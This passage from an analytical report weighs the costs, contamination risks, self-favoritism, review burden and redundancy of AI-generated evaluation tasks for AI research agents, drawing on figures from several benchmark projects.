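Faulty tasks can cancel the saving. Suppose AI cuts the design cost of a TasteVal task from $3,570 to $714, but some faults appear only during the first expert attempt. Each faulty task then wastes $9,837, the reduced design cost plus $9,123 for the attempt. The $2,856 saved on each sound task covers these losses only if fewer than about 22% of all tasks are faulty, assuming that people working alone would have made no such faults. *SUPER* inspected 100 tasks that GPT-4o had written and found 19 infeasible. That rate would use up about four fifths of the saving. A newer model should do better, but evaluators should still test AI-built tasks thoroughly before paying experts to attempt them.

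### Whether the tasks are new to the model

A model that generates a task draws on the papers and code in its training data, so it may produce problems whose solutions are also in that data. Most pipelines start from public material, which makes this more likely.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Tasks kept | Human role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EXP-Bench* | 51 papers and their code | 461 | Light review of every task | Testing |
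| *ML-AutoResearch* | Mostly public datasets | 555 | None | Training |
| *MLExpert* | Kaggle competitions | 154 | Final review | Training |
| *Recursive Synthesis* | 639 existing tasks | 37,484 | No human authoring | Training |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working programs | 30 | Not described | Testing |

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 is based partly on well-known programs, including the database SQLite and the web server nginx. Hidden scenarios stop a solver from copying the examples, but it can still use what it remembers about how a program like SQLite works.

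Some builders do check for overlap, but they do it to avoid leaking benchmarks. Cai and colleagues compared their 555 tasks with two benchmarks and found no shared sequence of eight words. Only six tasks were even moderately similar to a benchmark task. Training on the tasks would therefore not leak those benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't show whether anyone has published a solution to one of the tasks.

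AI may be able to help with that search too. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Fable 5.0 web access and up to 100 turns to check whether the methods in each of 540 model submissions already existed. It classified none of the submissions as containing an invented component. A builder could run the same kind of search on a proposed task and discard the task if the model finds an existing solution. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because the model may have missed a paper or searched for the wrong term.

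Building a private task with a commercial model also risks its secrecy, because the builder sends the instructions, the hidden data and perhaps the solution to another company, which might train on them. Running an open model on the builder's own machines avoids this risk but may lower quality.

### Whether the tasks favor the model that built them

The builder model may write instructions in a style it understands well or choose problems that suit its strengths, which could give it an advantage on those tasks. The selection process in *ML-AutoResearch* could also favor GPT-5, because it keeps a task only if GPT-5 can run it without an error, and so may discard sound tasks that GPT-5 handles badly along with the broken ones. *Gym-Anything* builds tasks around a particular agent's failures, which would tend to make that agent look worse than an equally good one.

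The little evidence available doesn't show that a model has a large advantage on tasks it built. Li, Shi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote their tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not. Both solved about 72% of the original tasks under the strictest criterion. In the last round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 4% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7%, but a small advantage would be hard to see in scores so close to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger on other long tasks, so its lead might have been wider if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not written these.

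Favoritism can also enter through grading. In *EXP-Bench*, OpenAI's o3-mini judged the submissions and was also the top-ranked model. It scored 0.5% on 420 fully checked tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4% on 235, or about two tasks against one. o3-mini gave itself higher marks for experimental design and conclusions but gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet much higher marks for implementation (35.0% against 20.3%), so it did not always favor its own work. Still, a ranking that depends on one task could easily change with a different judge.

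An evaluator can test for this bias by having models from two developers each build half of the tasks. If each model does relatively better on its own half, the tasks favor their builders. But with only a few tasks in each half, the test would detect only a large bias.

### Review and repetition

Once AI can produce tasks quickly, the time people need to review them limits the size of a suite. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) generated 212 tasks from 31 public code repositories, picked by hand partly to keep the audit manageable. Reviewing all 37,484 tasks from *Recursive Synthesis* at 10 minutes each would take about 6,200 hours. At $119 an hour, that would cost $743,000, roughly 400 times as much as generating the tasks (our calculation).

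If reviewing a candidate takes v hours and a share q of candidates pass, the labor per accepted task is

v / q

hours. With a six-hour review, AI construction takes less labor than 30 hours of manual work as long as more than 20% of candidates pass. *EnactToM* kept about one candidate in 13, which would mean 78 hours of review per accepted task if people had to read every candidate. Automated checks therefore have to remove most of the bad ones first.

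For a training set, people can review a random sample and accept the remaining errors, but a small test suite needs a full review of every task. The most reliable way to review a long research task is to have a skilled person attempt it, which took the median TasteVal expert 67 hours. Evaluators who need human baselines anyway can use the first baseline as a final test of the task, while those who save money by estimating task lengths instead lose this check.

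A large set of generated tasks can also contain less information than its size suggests. All 37,484 tasks in *Recursive Synthesis* descend from 363 of the original 639. If the families descended from each original task were equally large, and results within each family had a correlation of only 0.1, the whole set would provide about as much information as 3,300 independent tasks (our calculation). The tasks also became more alike. The typical similarity between a task and its closest neighbor rose from 0.22 in the first round to 0.46 in the last, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Machine learning and AI made up 0.3% of the original tasks, or about two of them, and had disappeared by the fifth round.

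If an evaluator has AI make 10 versions of each of eight original tasks, and results on versions of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 tasks give about as much information as 14.5 independent ones (80 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The evaluator would pay 10 times as much for runs as with one version of each task, but get less than twice the information. Versions are more useful for replacing a task that leaks, as long as the replacement needs a different solution.

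### Comparing AI-built and human-built tasks

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of expert and generated tasks, although its subject is physics. The researchers got 37 tasks from experts and used an automated pipeline to generate another 47 from published papers and datasets that people had selected. An expert then reviewed the generated tasks. Across nine combinations of model and software, the average score was 1.88 on the expert tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. The researchers think the generated tasks were easier because they had a narrower scope and required fewer judgments in sequence. But the models that ran in Claude Code ranked in the same order on both sets, so the generated tasks could still be used to tell them apart.

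This comparison measures how agents perform on the finished tasks, not how much labor AI saved, and the two sets of tasks cover different problems. None of these projects appears to have had people build comparable tasks with and without AI while recording their hours and the faults reviewers later found. The 80% saving in the calculations is therefore an assumption.

An evaluator could measure how much building time AI saves by randomly assigning task specifications to builders who are allowed to use AI and builders who are not. If building times typically vary by a factor of two between tasks, the evaluator would need about 16 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the average time. At 30 hours per task without AI and 15 with it, this would take 720 hours and cost about $86,000 (arithmetic). The evaluator could use any sound tasks the experiment produced.
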